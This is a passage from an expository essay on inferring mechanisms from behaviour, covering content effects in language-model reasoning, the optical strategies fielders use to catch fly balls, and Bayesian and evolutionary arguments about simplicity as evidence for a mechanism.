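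Those models are several generations old, but some newer ones still show the pattern. Abe and colleagues gave nine open models 80 selection problems with rules about what people must or must not do, and 80 with descriptive rules. Every model did better with the rules about conduct. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved all the problems about conduct but only 70% of the descriptive ones. The smaller gpt-oss-20b also seemed to show matching bias. With affirmative rules about conduct, it chose the not-Q card 55% of the time, but when the rule negated Q, so that the correct card was the one the rule mentioned, it chose that card 95% of the time.

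Two systems can make similar errors, or no errors at all, and still work by different mechanisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition on 960 syllogisms in which each system's score is its accuracy divided by a penalty that grows with its content effect. The paper's entry combined a language model with formal verification. Such a system might judge syllogisms without regard to content because a separate program checks the logic, even if the language model alone would confuse validity with believability.

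*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) investigates how GPT-2 Medium, a small model, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early in its processing, the model favours B, as if repeating the opening premise. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then responds to the repeated B and suppresses it, while other heads carry C to the final position. Performance fell when the researchers disabled this circuit, but the model could still do the task when they disabled the remaining heads instead.

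The circuit works for letters of the alphabet, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the terms. With real words, the model still needed the circuit, but additional attention heads that carried world knowledge also contributed to the answer. This resembles the view that general rules exist but are not sufficient. The rule "If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C" still describes the model's steps poorly, because the model arrives at C largely by suppressing a repeated word. The researchers concluded that it had not learned abstract logical operations.

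In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed a direction in a model's internal activity that separates arguments it judges valid from those it judges invalid, by subtracting the average activity for "invalid" from the average for "valid". They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the model's judgements about whether statements were true. The two directions were similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.5 to 0.6 in their main models (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Directions for harmlessness and for category relations were not comparably similar to the validity direction.

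Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction often reversed a model's judgement of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction could reverse its judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, content effects were larger when the two directions were more similar. These results are better evidence of a mixed mechanism than any pattern of answers. But when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their content effects fell sharply, while the similarity between the directions did not reliably change. So the overlap can't be the whole explanation, and something in the written steps must reduce its influence on the answer.

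Writing out steps does not always protect against content effects. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examined models evaluating solutions with valid final answers but invalid reasoning. As a model worked through its evaluation, its internal representation of the reasoning's validity tended to shift towards "valid", matching the answer. This resembles belief bias in people, but in a model one can observe the shift before it gives its judgement.

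If validity and plausibility overlap, an intervention might separate them. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that altering a model's internal activity during a syllogism can reduce content effects and improve accuracy. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to take a model's activity on a syllogism about flowers and water and predict its activity on the same syllogism with letters in place of the words. They then pushed the model towards the predicted activity. Across six models, a score combining accuracy with freedom from belief bias rose from an average of 58.1 to 97.0 in English. It also rose in nine languages the networks had not been trained on, though by much less in Bengali, Swahili and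 Telugu.

These results show that the models can produce the right answer from a more abstract representation of the problem, but the large improvement suggests that an unaltered model often doesn't form such a representation when the problem is about flowers.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) seems at first to contradict this picture of mixed representations. Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the fewest directions that would preserve a model's judgements of simple conditional arguments when they removed all other variation from one layer of its processing. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The directions also worked for arguments made of invented words. Removing these directions reduced the models' logical accuracy to about chance but largely spared factual knowledge and multiplication.

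This is good evidence that a model can keep its judgement of validity apart from its store of facts. It is compatible with Bertolazzi and colleagues' findings, because a belief could influence a judgement of validity even if the directions that carry the judgement contain no facts. Those directions, of which there are at most two, may also carry only the verdict, which takes a single bit, and not the computation that produced it. They appear at about the depth where the verdict first becomes easy to read from the model's activity, and earlier layers need more directions to preserve the same performance. The test arguments, such as one about whether a pink desk is cool, did not set logic against strong beliefs. Repeating the experiment with arguments about cigarettes and addiction would show whether belief affects the verdict before the verdict reaches those directions.

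## Catching a ball and explaining behaviour "as if"

A few equations can predict where a ball will land from its speed and direction as it leaves the bat. An outfielder, the baseball player who stands far from the batter to catch long hits, usually gets to the same place in time. So the equations also predict where a good outfielder will end up, but they may not correspond to anything in the outfielder.

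For some purposes this may not matter. An as-if model is meant to predict behaviour, not to describe the process behind it. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of such models in 1953, using the example of an expert billiard player. The player's shots can be predicted well by assuming that he knows the mathematical formulas for the best paths, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates very quickly. Friedman did not believe that billiard players do this, but he trusted the prediction because a player who could not somehow reach much the same results would not be an expert. He thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to maximise their profits.

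This argument works best for successful shots. All experts pot easy balls, whatever method they use, but their misses depend on how they judge angles and move the cue. The formulas don't predict which shots an expert will miss, or what the expert would do on a slightly sloping table.

### Dawkins and the differential equations

Richard Dawkins applied the same idea to catching in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He wrote that a man who throws a ball high in the air and catches it "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations" to predict its path. (A differential equation relates a quantity to its rate of change.) He added that at some subconscious level "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on". In *Embodied Heuristics* (2021), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer quotes these remarks as an account of how players catch fly balls (balls hit high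 into the air). He acknowledges the words "as if", but objects that Dawkins leaves the actual process a mystery.

The remark comes from a chapter on altruism between relatives. Dawkins had imagined an animal that finds some mushrooms and decides whether to call others to share them, weighting the benefit to each by how closely related they are. He used the ball to help answer the possible objection that animals can't do such sums. Natural selection, he argued, could give an animal rules that make it act roughly as if it had done them. The man catching the ball serves much the same purpose as Friedman's billiard player.

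The sentence about the subconscious is harder to read this way. If "functionally equivalent" means only that the man ends up in the position the equations give, the remark is a claim about behaviour and is hard to dispute. If it means that something in his head predicts the ball's path, it is a claim about mechanism and could be false. Even then, evidence about outfielders would not quite refute it, because someone who throws a ball up himself knows how hard he threw it and barely has to move.

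Others have clearly meant prediction as a mechanism. According to the 2013 article *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, Saxberg suggested that outfielders perceive the ball's initial speed, direction and angle and feed them into an internal simulation of its flight, so that they can run to the predicted landing point and wait.

### Chapman's 1968 result

An outfielder may not need any of those quantities. "Catching a Baseball", a 1968 article by the physicist Seville Chapman, suggests a way to catch a ball without working out velocity, angle and acceleration. Ptak (2014) recommends the article in a blog post, but describes the outfielder doing these calculations in his head.

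Suppose that a ball is flying straight towards a fielder and there is no air resistance. Let v be the ball's horizontal speed, T its total time in the air and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Measured from the fielder's eye level, the ball's height after t seconds is

y = (g/2) t(T − t),

which is zero at the start and at time T. Suppose also that the fielder runs away from the batter at a constant speed u and reaches the landing point exactly when the ball does. The horizontal gap between them shrinks at speed v − u and closes at time T, so it is

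x = (v − u)(T − t).

The gaze angle α is the angle between the horizontal and the line from the fielder's eye to the ball. Its tangent is y/x, and T − t cancels:

tan α = gt / (2(v − u)).

Since only t changes during the flight, the tangent rises at a steady rate.

For example, a ball that starts with horizontal and upward speeds of 20 metres per second each stays in the air for 2 × 20/9.8 = 4.08 seconds and lands 81.6 metres away. A fielder who starts at 70 metres has to cover 11.6 metres, at about 2.85 metres per second. For this fielder, the tangent rises by 0.286 every second.

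A fielder who stands still sees something different. If the fielder is d metres from the batter, the ball needs R = d/v seconds to cover that distance, and the tangent is

tan α = (g/2v) × t(T − t)/(R − t).

Differentiating twice gives its acceleration:

−(g/v) × R(R − T)/(R − t)³.

If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, R equals T and the acceleration is zero. If the ball will pass overhead, R is less than T, and the tangent rises faster and faster until the ball is directly above the fielder. If the ball will fall short, R is greater than T and the tangent's rise slows. The table gives the tangent for the ball in the example.

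| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from 70 m to the landing point at 2.85 m/s | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.857 |
| Stands at 70 m, and the ball passes overhead | 0.302 | 0.680 | 1.590 |
| Stands at the landing point, 81.6 m | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
| Stands at 95 m, and the ball falls short | 0.201 | 0.371 | 0.454 |

The fielder can therefore find out which way to run without knowing the ball's speed, its distance or the strength of gravity.

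### From a geometrical fact to a method

Chapman's geometry does not yet explain how anyone catches a ball. McLeod and Dienes (1996) point out in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* that a fielder who sets off at exactly the right constant speed must already know where and when the ball will land. Real balls also don't follow Chapman's parabola, because air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by as much as 40%.

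McLeod and Dienes solve both problems by dropping the constant running speed. The fielder watches the ball briefly, then runs so that the tangent keeps rising at whatever rate it has reached. As the ball comes down to eye level, y approaches zero. If the tangent, y/x, has been rising steadily, it is still a positive, finite number, so x must approach zero too. The fielder and the ball therefore meet. This argument holds for any shape of the ball's path, provided the fielder can run fast enough.

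Suppose the fielder at 70 metres stands still for the first half second. By then the tangent is rising at 0.30 per second. To hold that rate, the fielder has to average about 1.9 metres per second for the next half second, 3.2 for the second after that, and then about 3.5 or 3.6 until the catch. The fielder never runs at a constant speed for long and is still moving when the ball arrives.

To see whether people run like this, McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired balls that landed in front of or behind them. The catchers were nearly always still running when they made the catch, unless they had to run only a metre or two. Their speeds followed no common pattern. They accelerated throughout long runs, but sped up and then slowed down on short ones. But the acceleration of the tangent stayed close to zero. In a sample of 42 catches, it differed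 reliably from zero in only three.

The researchers then fired some balls higher, so they took about four seconds to land instead of three. Someone who knew where the ball would land could have used the extra second to get there early and wait. The fielder they filmed ran more slowly instead, and again arrived at the same time as the ball.

McLeod and Dienes cautioned that fielders might know where the ball will land but not use that knowledge. They added that the films did not show how fielders keep the tangent's acceleration near zero. Fielders might not represent a tangent at all, because slowing the rise of the gaze angle by the right amount as it gets steeper has the same effect. The formula describes what stays constant in a successful run, but different steps could keep it constant.

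### Three rules for catching

Popular accounts often give a simpler rule. Gigerenzer and Gray (2017), in *A Simple Heuristic Successfully Used by Humans, Animals, and Machines*, describe what Gigerenzer calls the gaze heuristic. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores much of the available information.) The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Gigerenzer and Gray specify that this works when the ball is already high in the air.

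The fielder at 95 metres, who has to run forward 13.4 metres to catch the ball in the example, shows why that condition is important. After one second, the tangent of the gaze angle is 0.201. To keep it there for another second while the ball climbs, the fielder would have to run 46 metres backwards. If the fielder instead stands still until the angle stops rising, the ball is already well on its way down, and only 1.1 seconds remain to cover the 13.4 metres. McLeod and Dienes's fielders let the angle increase throughout the run.

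For balls that are not yet high, *Embodied Heuristics* gives a second version, which says to run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. If the rate refers to the image's height on an imaginary upright screen, this is the same as keeping the tangent of the angle rising steadily, which researchers call optical acceleration cancellation. If it refers to the angle itself, the rule is different and works less well, because McLeod and Dienes showed that someone who lets the angle rise at a constant rate runs back too slowly for some balls that skilled fielders catch.

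Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a rule called the linear optical trajectory in 1995. When a ball is heading to one side, its image moves sideways as well as up. Under this rule, the fielder runs so that the image follows a straight line. If the image has moved two units up for every unit sideways, the fielder keeps it moving in that proportion. The rule was attractive partly because fielders would not have to control the two directions separately.

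| Rule | What the fielder keeps constant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gaze angle | α | can send the fielder the wrong way while the ball is rising |
| Optical acceleration cancellation | the rate at which tan α rises | needs a second rule for running sideways |
| Linear optical trajectory | tan α / tan β, where β is the ball's horizontal angle from its starting point | cannot guide a fielder when the ball comes straight on |

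When a ball comes straight at a fielder, its image moves along a vertical line whatever the fielder does. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014) make this point in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* and add that, according to several critics, fielders can see a straight trajectory even when they miss the ball.

The constant-angle rule is the shortest of the three and the easiest to remember, but it has the least support as a description of a whole catch. It works better for two objects moving steadily across a flat surface. Sailors, for example, learn that another boat is on a collision course if it stays at the same angle, and they can apply this rule without tangents.

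### Changing the ball's flight

On an ordinary catch, someone who follows one of these rules and someone who predicts the landing point can take similar paths. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) distinguished between these strategies by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. According to Brown University, where they did the work, eight baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls in a space about 12 metres square. Some of the balls followed physically impossible paths.

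A fielder who calculated the landing point at the start of the flight should keep heading for that point after the change. One who keeps the ball's image on a straight line should change how far they run sideways as well as forwards or backwards, because the rule ties the two together. One who cancels optical acceleration should run forwards or backwards in response. The players' movements supported acceleration cancellation. The Los Angeles Times (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that vision guides the movement "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory".

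This is strong evidence against a single prediction at the start of the flight, but weaker evidence against a prediction that the fielder keeps revising, because a fielder doing that would also respond when the ball changed course. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), who support the linear trajectory, accept that fielders cancel optical acceleration, but they treat the linear trajectory as an extension of that strategy and question tests that use abrupt changes in virtual reality.

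Eye movements also suggest that fielders don't rely on a single early prediction. Postma and colleagues fired tennis balls towards women who were experienced in ball sports and wore eye trackers. When the women made a catch, they had looked at the ball for about 95% of its flight, even when running at close to full speed. Someone who had already worked out the landing point wouldn't need to keep watching the ball, though someone who was revising a prediction would.

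Mistakes can help distinguish mechanisms, as they did with the adding machines. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) examines balls that go up almost vertically from the bat. Spin can make such a ball loop near the top of its flight, and even professionals sometimes dance about underneath it. The paper argues that optical rules which work well for ordinary fly balls would misdirect a fielder in just this way. Friedman's kind of model assumes only that experts get good results, so it would not have predicted these mistakes. But a fielder who predicted the ball's path without allowing for its spin could also go wrong, so the mistakes are mainly evidence against the idea that fielders predict the path accurately.

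### Catching as optimal control

Gigerenzer treats calculation and heuristics as rival explanations. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues showed that a simulated fielder can calculate a great deal and still behave as if it were following the heuristics.

Their fielder never knows exactly where the ball is. It keeps a probability distribution over the positions and speeds of the ball and itself, and updates this after every noisy observation. The observations are less reliable when the ball is far away or near the edge of its field of view. At each moment the program plans a whole series of movements, carries out the first, observes again and makes a new plan. The best plan is the one with the lowest total cost, which in simplified form is

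cost = final distance from the ball² + final uncertainty + uncertainty along the way + effort,

with a weight on each term. The researchers limited the fielder's speed using data from the sprinter Usain Bolt and made it slower when running backwards.

In one simulation, the ball travelled 15 metres in three seconds and the fielder started about six metres from where it would land. The fielder watched the ball throughout and ran along a slight curve, as people do. The tangent of its gaze angle rose steadily, the image of the ball followed a nearly straight line, and the fielder's bearing to the ball stayed within about five degrees. The program contained no rules for producing these three patterns. They emerged because looking at the ball reduced uncertainty and the fielder had time to keep looking.

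When the ball was going too far overhead to reach by running backwards, the best plan was to turn away, sprint and look round again near the landing point. The tangent then no longer rose steadily, and the other rules failed too. Whether the fielder relied on watching or prediction depended on how predictable the ball was and how long the fielder's reaction time was relative to the flight. The most famous catch in baseball looks like a case of prediction. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown University's account suggests that Mays may have been lucky, and that the catch is famous because fielders rarely turn their backs.

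These simulations weaken the inference from a pattern in a fielder's gaze to a simple rule in the fielder's head, but they don't support the opposite conclusion, that people minimise the cost function. Belousov and colleagues describe their account as an explanation at Marr's computational level, so it leaves open how a brain arrives at the solution. Someone who had learned by trial and error to cancel optical acceleration might behave almost optimally without representing uncertainty.

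Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, show how this could happen. They let a program learn, from simulated camera input alone, how to move to catch a ball coming straight towards it. It found a strategy equivalent to Chapman's. The program found this strategy through a form of optimisation, but the strategy itself did not involve predicting the ball's flight.

Höfer and colleagues also compared fielders that estimate positions in metres with fielders that use only angles. Those that estimate positions coped better with random noise in seeing and moving, because a model of the ball's flight smooths out errors, but they coped worse with air resistance that the model left out. The researchers concluded that the important difference was the information each kind used. The angles alone don't determine how they will change next, so one can't simply add a predictive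 model to the angle-based strategy.

### Changing gravity

Another way to tell the two kinds of fielder apart is to change something that only one of them takes into account. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration does not need to know the strength of gravity or the size of the ball. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) describes a model that uses both.

The model works out the ball's distance from its known size s and the angle θ that it takes up in the field of view. The distance is about s/θ. If the gaze angle is rising at a rate ω when the flight begins, the ball's upward speed is about ωs/θ, and the time until it comes back down is

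2ωs / (gθ).

The model combines this time with the ball's sideways and forward motion to estimate where the ball will land, and keeps updating the estimate as the fielder runs.

The researchers had people chase a virtual football that landed three metres from where they started. On some trials they made gravity 10% stronger or weaker, and on others they made the ball 10% larger or smaller. With stronger gravity, people moved further away from the ball's path, as they would if they overestimated the time left. Acceleration cancellation did not reproduce this pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model did if its value for gravity was a weighted average of normal gravity (19%) and the simulated gravity (81%). When gravity is 10% stronger than normal, this average makes the initial estimate of the flight time only about 2% too long, or 0.06 seconds for a flight of 3.5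 seconds.

This is the best evidence so far that runners use something more than a steadily rising tangent, but it comes from 11 people covering short distances, without air resistance. Changing the ball's size had little reliable effect on their paths, although the formula includes size as well as gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people could see the ball's true size or infer it from its constant starting distance. They may be right, but an optical rule would also explain the result, since it doesn't use size.

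Aguado and López-Moliner note that their model and acceleration cancellation make almost the same predictions under normal gravity, which is why Fink's study could appear to support only one of them. This reply is more convincing for Fink's ordinary trials than for those with impossible flights, because Aguado and López-Moliner fitted their model only to their own data.

The researchers hid the ball for the last tenth of each flight and asked people to press a button when it would have returned to eye level. Here people relied more on normal gravity, giving it about half the weight, and the ball's size also affected their timing. When they couldn't see the ball, they seem to have used what they already knew about falling balls.

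### Heuristic or calculation

Gigerenzer argues that even if models should be judged only by their predictions, as Friedman held, the heuristic should be preferred to the trajectory model because it makes better ones. The heuristic predicts that fielders adjust their speed as they go, catch the ball while running, sometimes follow a curved path and don't know where the ball will land. The trajectory model predicts that they run straight to the landing point and, ideally, wait there.

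This is a good objection to that model, but in later models the fielder doesn't run straight to the landing point and wait. Belousov's simulated fielder follows a curve, and so does the one in *The predictive outfielder*. A fielder who can revise a prediction has little reason to rush to the first predicted landing point. The theories now differ only in their claim about what the fielder knows, which is difficult to test. Experienced players are poor at judging a ball's highest point and where it will come down, yet they catch it. But a prediction could guide a player's running even if the player can't report it.

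Some of what fielders know lies outside the optical rule. They can often tell that a ball is out of reach and give up the chase. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that acceleration cancellation could not explain these judgements, even with added limits on how fast a fielder can run and accelerate. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, note that earlier studies of Chapman's strategy had ignored the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing the ball and moving. A small amount of prediction might compensate for this delay without giving the fielder a landing point to run to.

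The word "calculation" therefore covers at least two claims. Any process that keeps the tangent rising steadily has to compare what the fielder sees now with what they saw a moment ago, and that could fairly be called calculation. Saxberg made the stronger claim that a state in the fielder represents the ball's future path. A fielder who only cancels optical acceleration has no such state, just as a neural network can predict orbits without having learned Newton's law. This fielder would not be strongly equivalent to one who keeps revising a prediction, even if both made the same catches.

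We can't use economy to choose between the two accounts. Cancelling optical acceleration is a short rule that needs no value for gravity, so it looks economical both to state and to use. But Belousov's cost function also fits on one line, and it covers catches that the rule can't, including those where the fielder has to turn away. It resembles what psychologists call resource-rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best use of limited resources. The cost function is the better description if we count the situations covered per line. As a procedure, it would take much more computation than the rule, because the fielder would have to solve it again at every step.

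A more direct test is to hide the ball earlier, while the fielder still has some way to run. A fielder with only the optical rule would then have nothing to guide them. If people still ran to the right place, that would show they can predict where a ball will land. But they might use that ability only when the ball disappears, so the result would not show that they had been predicting while they could still see it.

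## When simplicity is evidence about mechanism

In the disputes over grammar, memory, reasoning and catching, the argument from economy to mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. Two mechanisms would produce the observed behaviour equally well.
2. One of them is simpler.
3. So the simpler one is probably the real one.

The formula machine is simpler than the table machine and gives the same answers up to 100, but an observer who knows only this has no reason to guess that a machine uses the formula rather than the table. The guess becomes reasonable if the observer also knows that the machine came from a workshop where memory is expensive. Probability theory shows where such a fact enters the argument.

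### Equal fit and the odds

Let S be the simpler mechanism, C the more complex one and B the observed behaviour. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(S|B) / P(C|B) = [P(B|S) / P(B|C)] × [P(S) / P(C)].

The left side is the odds on S after the observer has seen B, and the last ratio is the prior odds. The middle ratio compares how strongly the two mechanisms predict B. If they predict it equally, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many observations of the same kind the observer makes. Simplicity can then favour S only through the prior odds, so anyone who uses the argument needs a reason for setting those odds in favour of S.

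Such a prior can outlast evidence against it. Suppose a psychologist thinks shared storage, in which people store each shared fact once, is ten times as likely as redundant storage. An experiment then finds no distance effect, which has a probability of 0.1 under shared storage and 0.8 under redundant storage. This result divides the odds by eight, leaving them at 1.25 to 1 in favor of shared storage.

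| Evidence so far | Odds on shared storage | Probability of shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| One experiment with no distance effect | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| A second, independent experiment with no distance effect | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |

The second experiment provides this much evidence only if it is independent of the first. If both used canaries and robins, what people already know about birds could have hidden the distance effect in both. This is one reason to teach people invented categories, as Murphy and colleagues did.

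Simplicity can also affect the ratio that compares predictions, but only when one mechanism predicts the behaviour better than the other. McFadden argues in *Razor sharp* that Bayesian inference already contains Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The usual reason is that a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results, so it gives less to the result that occurs. If someone filled the table machine with random 13-bit numbers, the chance that all 100 entries would be correct sums would be one in 2¹³⁰⁰. A page of correct sums would therefore overwhelmingly favour the formula machine.

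But whoever made the table presumably put the correct answers in it, in which case both machines predict the same page with certainty. This form of the razor penalises a mechanism for the other behaviour it could easily have produced, so it does not penalise a memory for storing many true facts about canaries.

### What a simplicity prior penalises

One way to choose prior odds is by description length. A hypothesis that takes L bits to state gets a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. A hypothesis only 3.3 bits shorter than another therefore has prior odds of 10 to 1 over it.

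In the past-tense example, a speaker who stores the rule, its exceptions and all 1,000 verb forms stores 15,500 more bits than one who stores only the rule and the exceptions. If each extra bit halved the prior probability, the prior odds against the redundant speaker would be 2¹⁵⁵⁰⁰ to 1. It would take more than 5,000 experiments, each favouring redundancy by eight to one, to make the odds even. No psychologist would demand that many experiments before concluding from word-frequency effects that speakers store redundant forms.

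The relevant measure is how much it takes to describe the speaker, not how much she stores. We can describe the redundant speaker by saying that she has the rule and the exceptions and keeps a copy of every form they produce, without listing the regular forms. If "keeps a copy" adds five bits to the description, the prior odds against her are 32 to 1, and two experiments that each favour redundancy by eight to one would reverse them. If it adds 30 bits, it takes ten such experiments to reach even odds. The number of bits depends on the language of description, and the speaker's behaviour does not determine which language to use.

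A preference for short descriptions therefore does not automatically imply a preference for small memories. To infer the second from the first, we need to know something about the particular system, such as which resources were scarce when it developed.

### Costs that shaped the system

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle's principle that "nature does nothing in vain" was about kinds of things, such as tigers, which by nature have properties that are good for them. Newton used the same phrase in his rules for reasoning about the whole universe, where it could not have this meaning. Arguments about brain mechanisms can use something like Aristotle's version, because researchers can investigate how a mechanism benefits and harms an animal.

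The best-developed attempt is efficient coding. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so a message that encodes each point separately is highly redundant. In the 1950s, the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode their messages to take advantage of this redundancy. Barlow's version would use fewer nerve cells without losing information, since one could reconstruct the original message from the shorter one.

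The idea can explain some details of the visual system. Many cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, respond best to an edge at a particular place and angle. *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles* explains that methods which remove only correlations between pairs of points do not produce edge-like filters from natural images. Independent component analysis also reduces more complicated dependencies, and it does produce them. This is a success for the idea, but Jan Eichhorn, Fabian Sinz and Matthias Bethge later calculated that the edge-like filters remove only slightly more redundancy than other filters. Such a small difference is a weak explanation of why the cells prefer edges.

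In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that his original idea had overemphasized compression and saving nerve cells. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while V1 alone probably has about a billion cells. He had once hoped that this arrangement could still be economical if most V1 cells were almost always silent, but later estimates of their activity were higher. If the cortex has more capacity than the optic nerve and no new information enters along the way, redundancy must increase.

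Barlow also explained why a compressed code would suit a brain badly. To learn what usually follows an event, an animal has to estimate how often the event occurs. In a compressed code, each cell helps represent many events, so no cell's activity provides a clean count of any of them. Ten cells that are each on or off can distinguish 1,024 events, but in the simpler of two models that Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin studied, estimating the frequencies of those events efficiently takes about as many cells as there are events.

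Barlow still held that brains need to discover the regularities in what they sense, but he now thought they should make these regularities explicit instead of removing them. His first theory correctly assumed that nerve cells take a lot of resources, but it wrongly left out what the animal does with the message. A theorist can't work out the best design from resource use alone.

In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's 2020 account of their method, resource-rational analysis, a theorist lists the procedures that a person's mind could run. The theorist finds the one with the highest expected benefit after a deduction for the time and other resources it is expected to use, then compares its predictions with behaviour and revises the assumptions about the mind's limits.

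They and their colleagues had used this approach to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. In a made-up example, the starting number is 16 units from the truth and each adjustment halves the remaining error. If the time spent on each adjustment matters as much as 1.5 units of error, the best plan is to make three adjustments and stop with an error of 2. If that time matters twice as much, the best plan is to make two and stop with an error of 4. People in a hurry should therefore show a larger bias.

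This makes economy testable if researchers can separately measure the resources an adjustment uses. If they choose that figure to fit the size of the bias, almost any bias will look like the best use of limited resources.

In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, researchers trained recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on a task that people had also done. Networks without added limits learned an optimal strategy quite unlike people's. The researchers then imposed different combinations of limits, including a processing bottleneck and a restricted working memory. The network with all the limits they had inferred from people's behaviour matched people best. This shows how much the best strategy depends on which resources are scarce, though the match is not fully independent evidence because the limits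 were themselves inferred from behaviour.

Evolution complicates any argument of this kind. The biologist François Jacob wrote in 1977 that natural selection is less like an engineer, who works from a plan and orders suitable materials, than a tinkerer, who uses whatever is lying around. One of his examples was the lung, which he said had started as a piece of the gullet in fish that swallowed air. Selection may favor each small saving, but it can't redesign an animal from scratch to make it more economical.

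Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought this made simplicity a poor guide. A Los Angeles Times review of his memoir (1988) quotes his warning that Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that chemistry and physics have no equivalent of natural selection, and that mathematicians and physicists who move into biology find the difference hard to appreciate.

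Crick had been such a physicist himself. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* describes two elegant ideas in early molecular biology that proved mistaken. The code that Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1957 is a good example of the danger. Cells read genes in groups of three chemical letters. With four letters, there are 64 possible triplets but only 20 amino acids. To explain how a cell detects where each triplet begins, the three men suggested that only some triplets have a meaning, and that reading from the wrong place always gives triplets that have none.

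A triplet such as AAA can't be in such a code, because two in a row make AAAAAA, which also contains AAA at the wrong places. That excludes four triplets. The other 60 fall into 20 sets of three rotations, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and at most one triplet from each set can have a meaning. The largest possible code therefore has exactly 20 meaningful triplets, which is the number of amino acids.

In 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found that a chain made only of the letter U produces the amino acid phenylalanine, although UUU should have been nonsense under the elegant comma-free code. Cells use 61 of the 64 triplets for amino acids and group the letters correctly by starting at a marked point. The comma-free code fitted the one number it had to explain, the 20 amino acids, and required no accidents of history, but the actual code contains many.

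### Learners that prefer short hypotheses

Even if evolution did not build an economical brain, people might still learn by looking for economical hypotheses. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi argued in 2003 that a preference for simplicity could unify much of cognitive science, from seeing objects to learning language. Infinitely many patterns fit any set of observations, and a learner can choose among them by preferring short descriptions.

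Ray Solomonoff proved that favoring shorter programs is a good way to predict. Suppose a program of K bits generates a sequence of zeros and ones, possibly with some randomness. If a learner gives every possible program a prior probability that halves with each additional bit of length, the expected total of the squared errors in its predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35K, however long the sequence is. No real learner can carry out the full calculation, and the theorem doesn't show that people approximate it, so evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

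In 2000, Jacob Feldman compared how hard people find categories to learn with the length of their shortest definitions. The definitions could use only "and", "or" and "not", and their length was the number of times they mentioned a feature. For objects that may or may not be large, dark and round, "large" takes one mention. "Large or dark but not both" takes four, because it has to be written as "(large and not dark) or (dark and not large)". "At least two of the three" takes five, and "an odd number of the three" takes ten. Feldman found that difficulty rose roughly in proportion to this length, but length and a preference for categories with fewer members together explained only about half of the variation in difficulty.

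The counts depend on which operations have their own word. If the language had a single word for "one or the other but not both", then "an odd number of the three" would take only three mentions, and "at least two of the three" would still take more. But people find the odd-number category by far the hardest. Feldman's results are therefore evidence about which operations people find easy, as well as whether they prefer short formulas.

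These results are weaker evidence that people have formulas in mind. A model that stores every example and compares new objects with them, giving more weight to the useful features, can reproduce nearly the same order of difficulty for these categories as people do. In 2007, Daniel Lafond and colleagues found signs that some people who used rules used longer ones than necessary.

Memory for sequences allows a more detailed test. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) proposed a small language that describes patterns of two sounds or two pictures as repetitions and alternations, which can be nested. Participants in five experiments tried to notice occasional changes in a repeating sequence. The longer the sequence's shortest description in this language, the worse they did. The length of that description predicted their performance better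 than six other theories of how people encode sequences.

Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, found that several brain regions were more active when people heard learned sequences with longer descriptions. These regions also responded less to wrong notes in those sequences, as one would expect if people predict complex sequences less well. This supports the language as a measure of difficulty, but does not yet show that the brain stores the formula.

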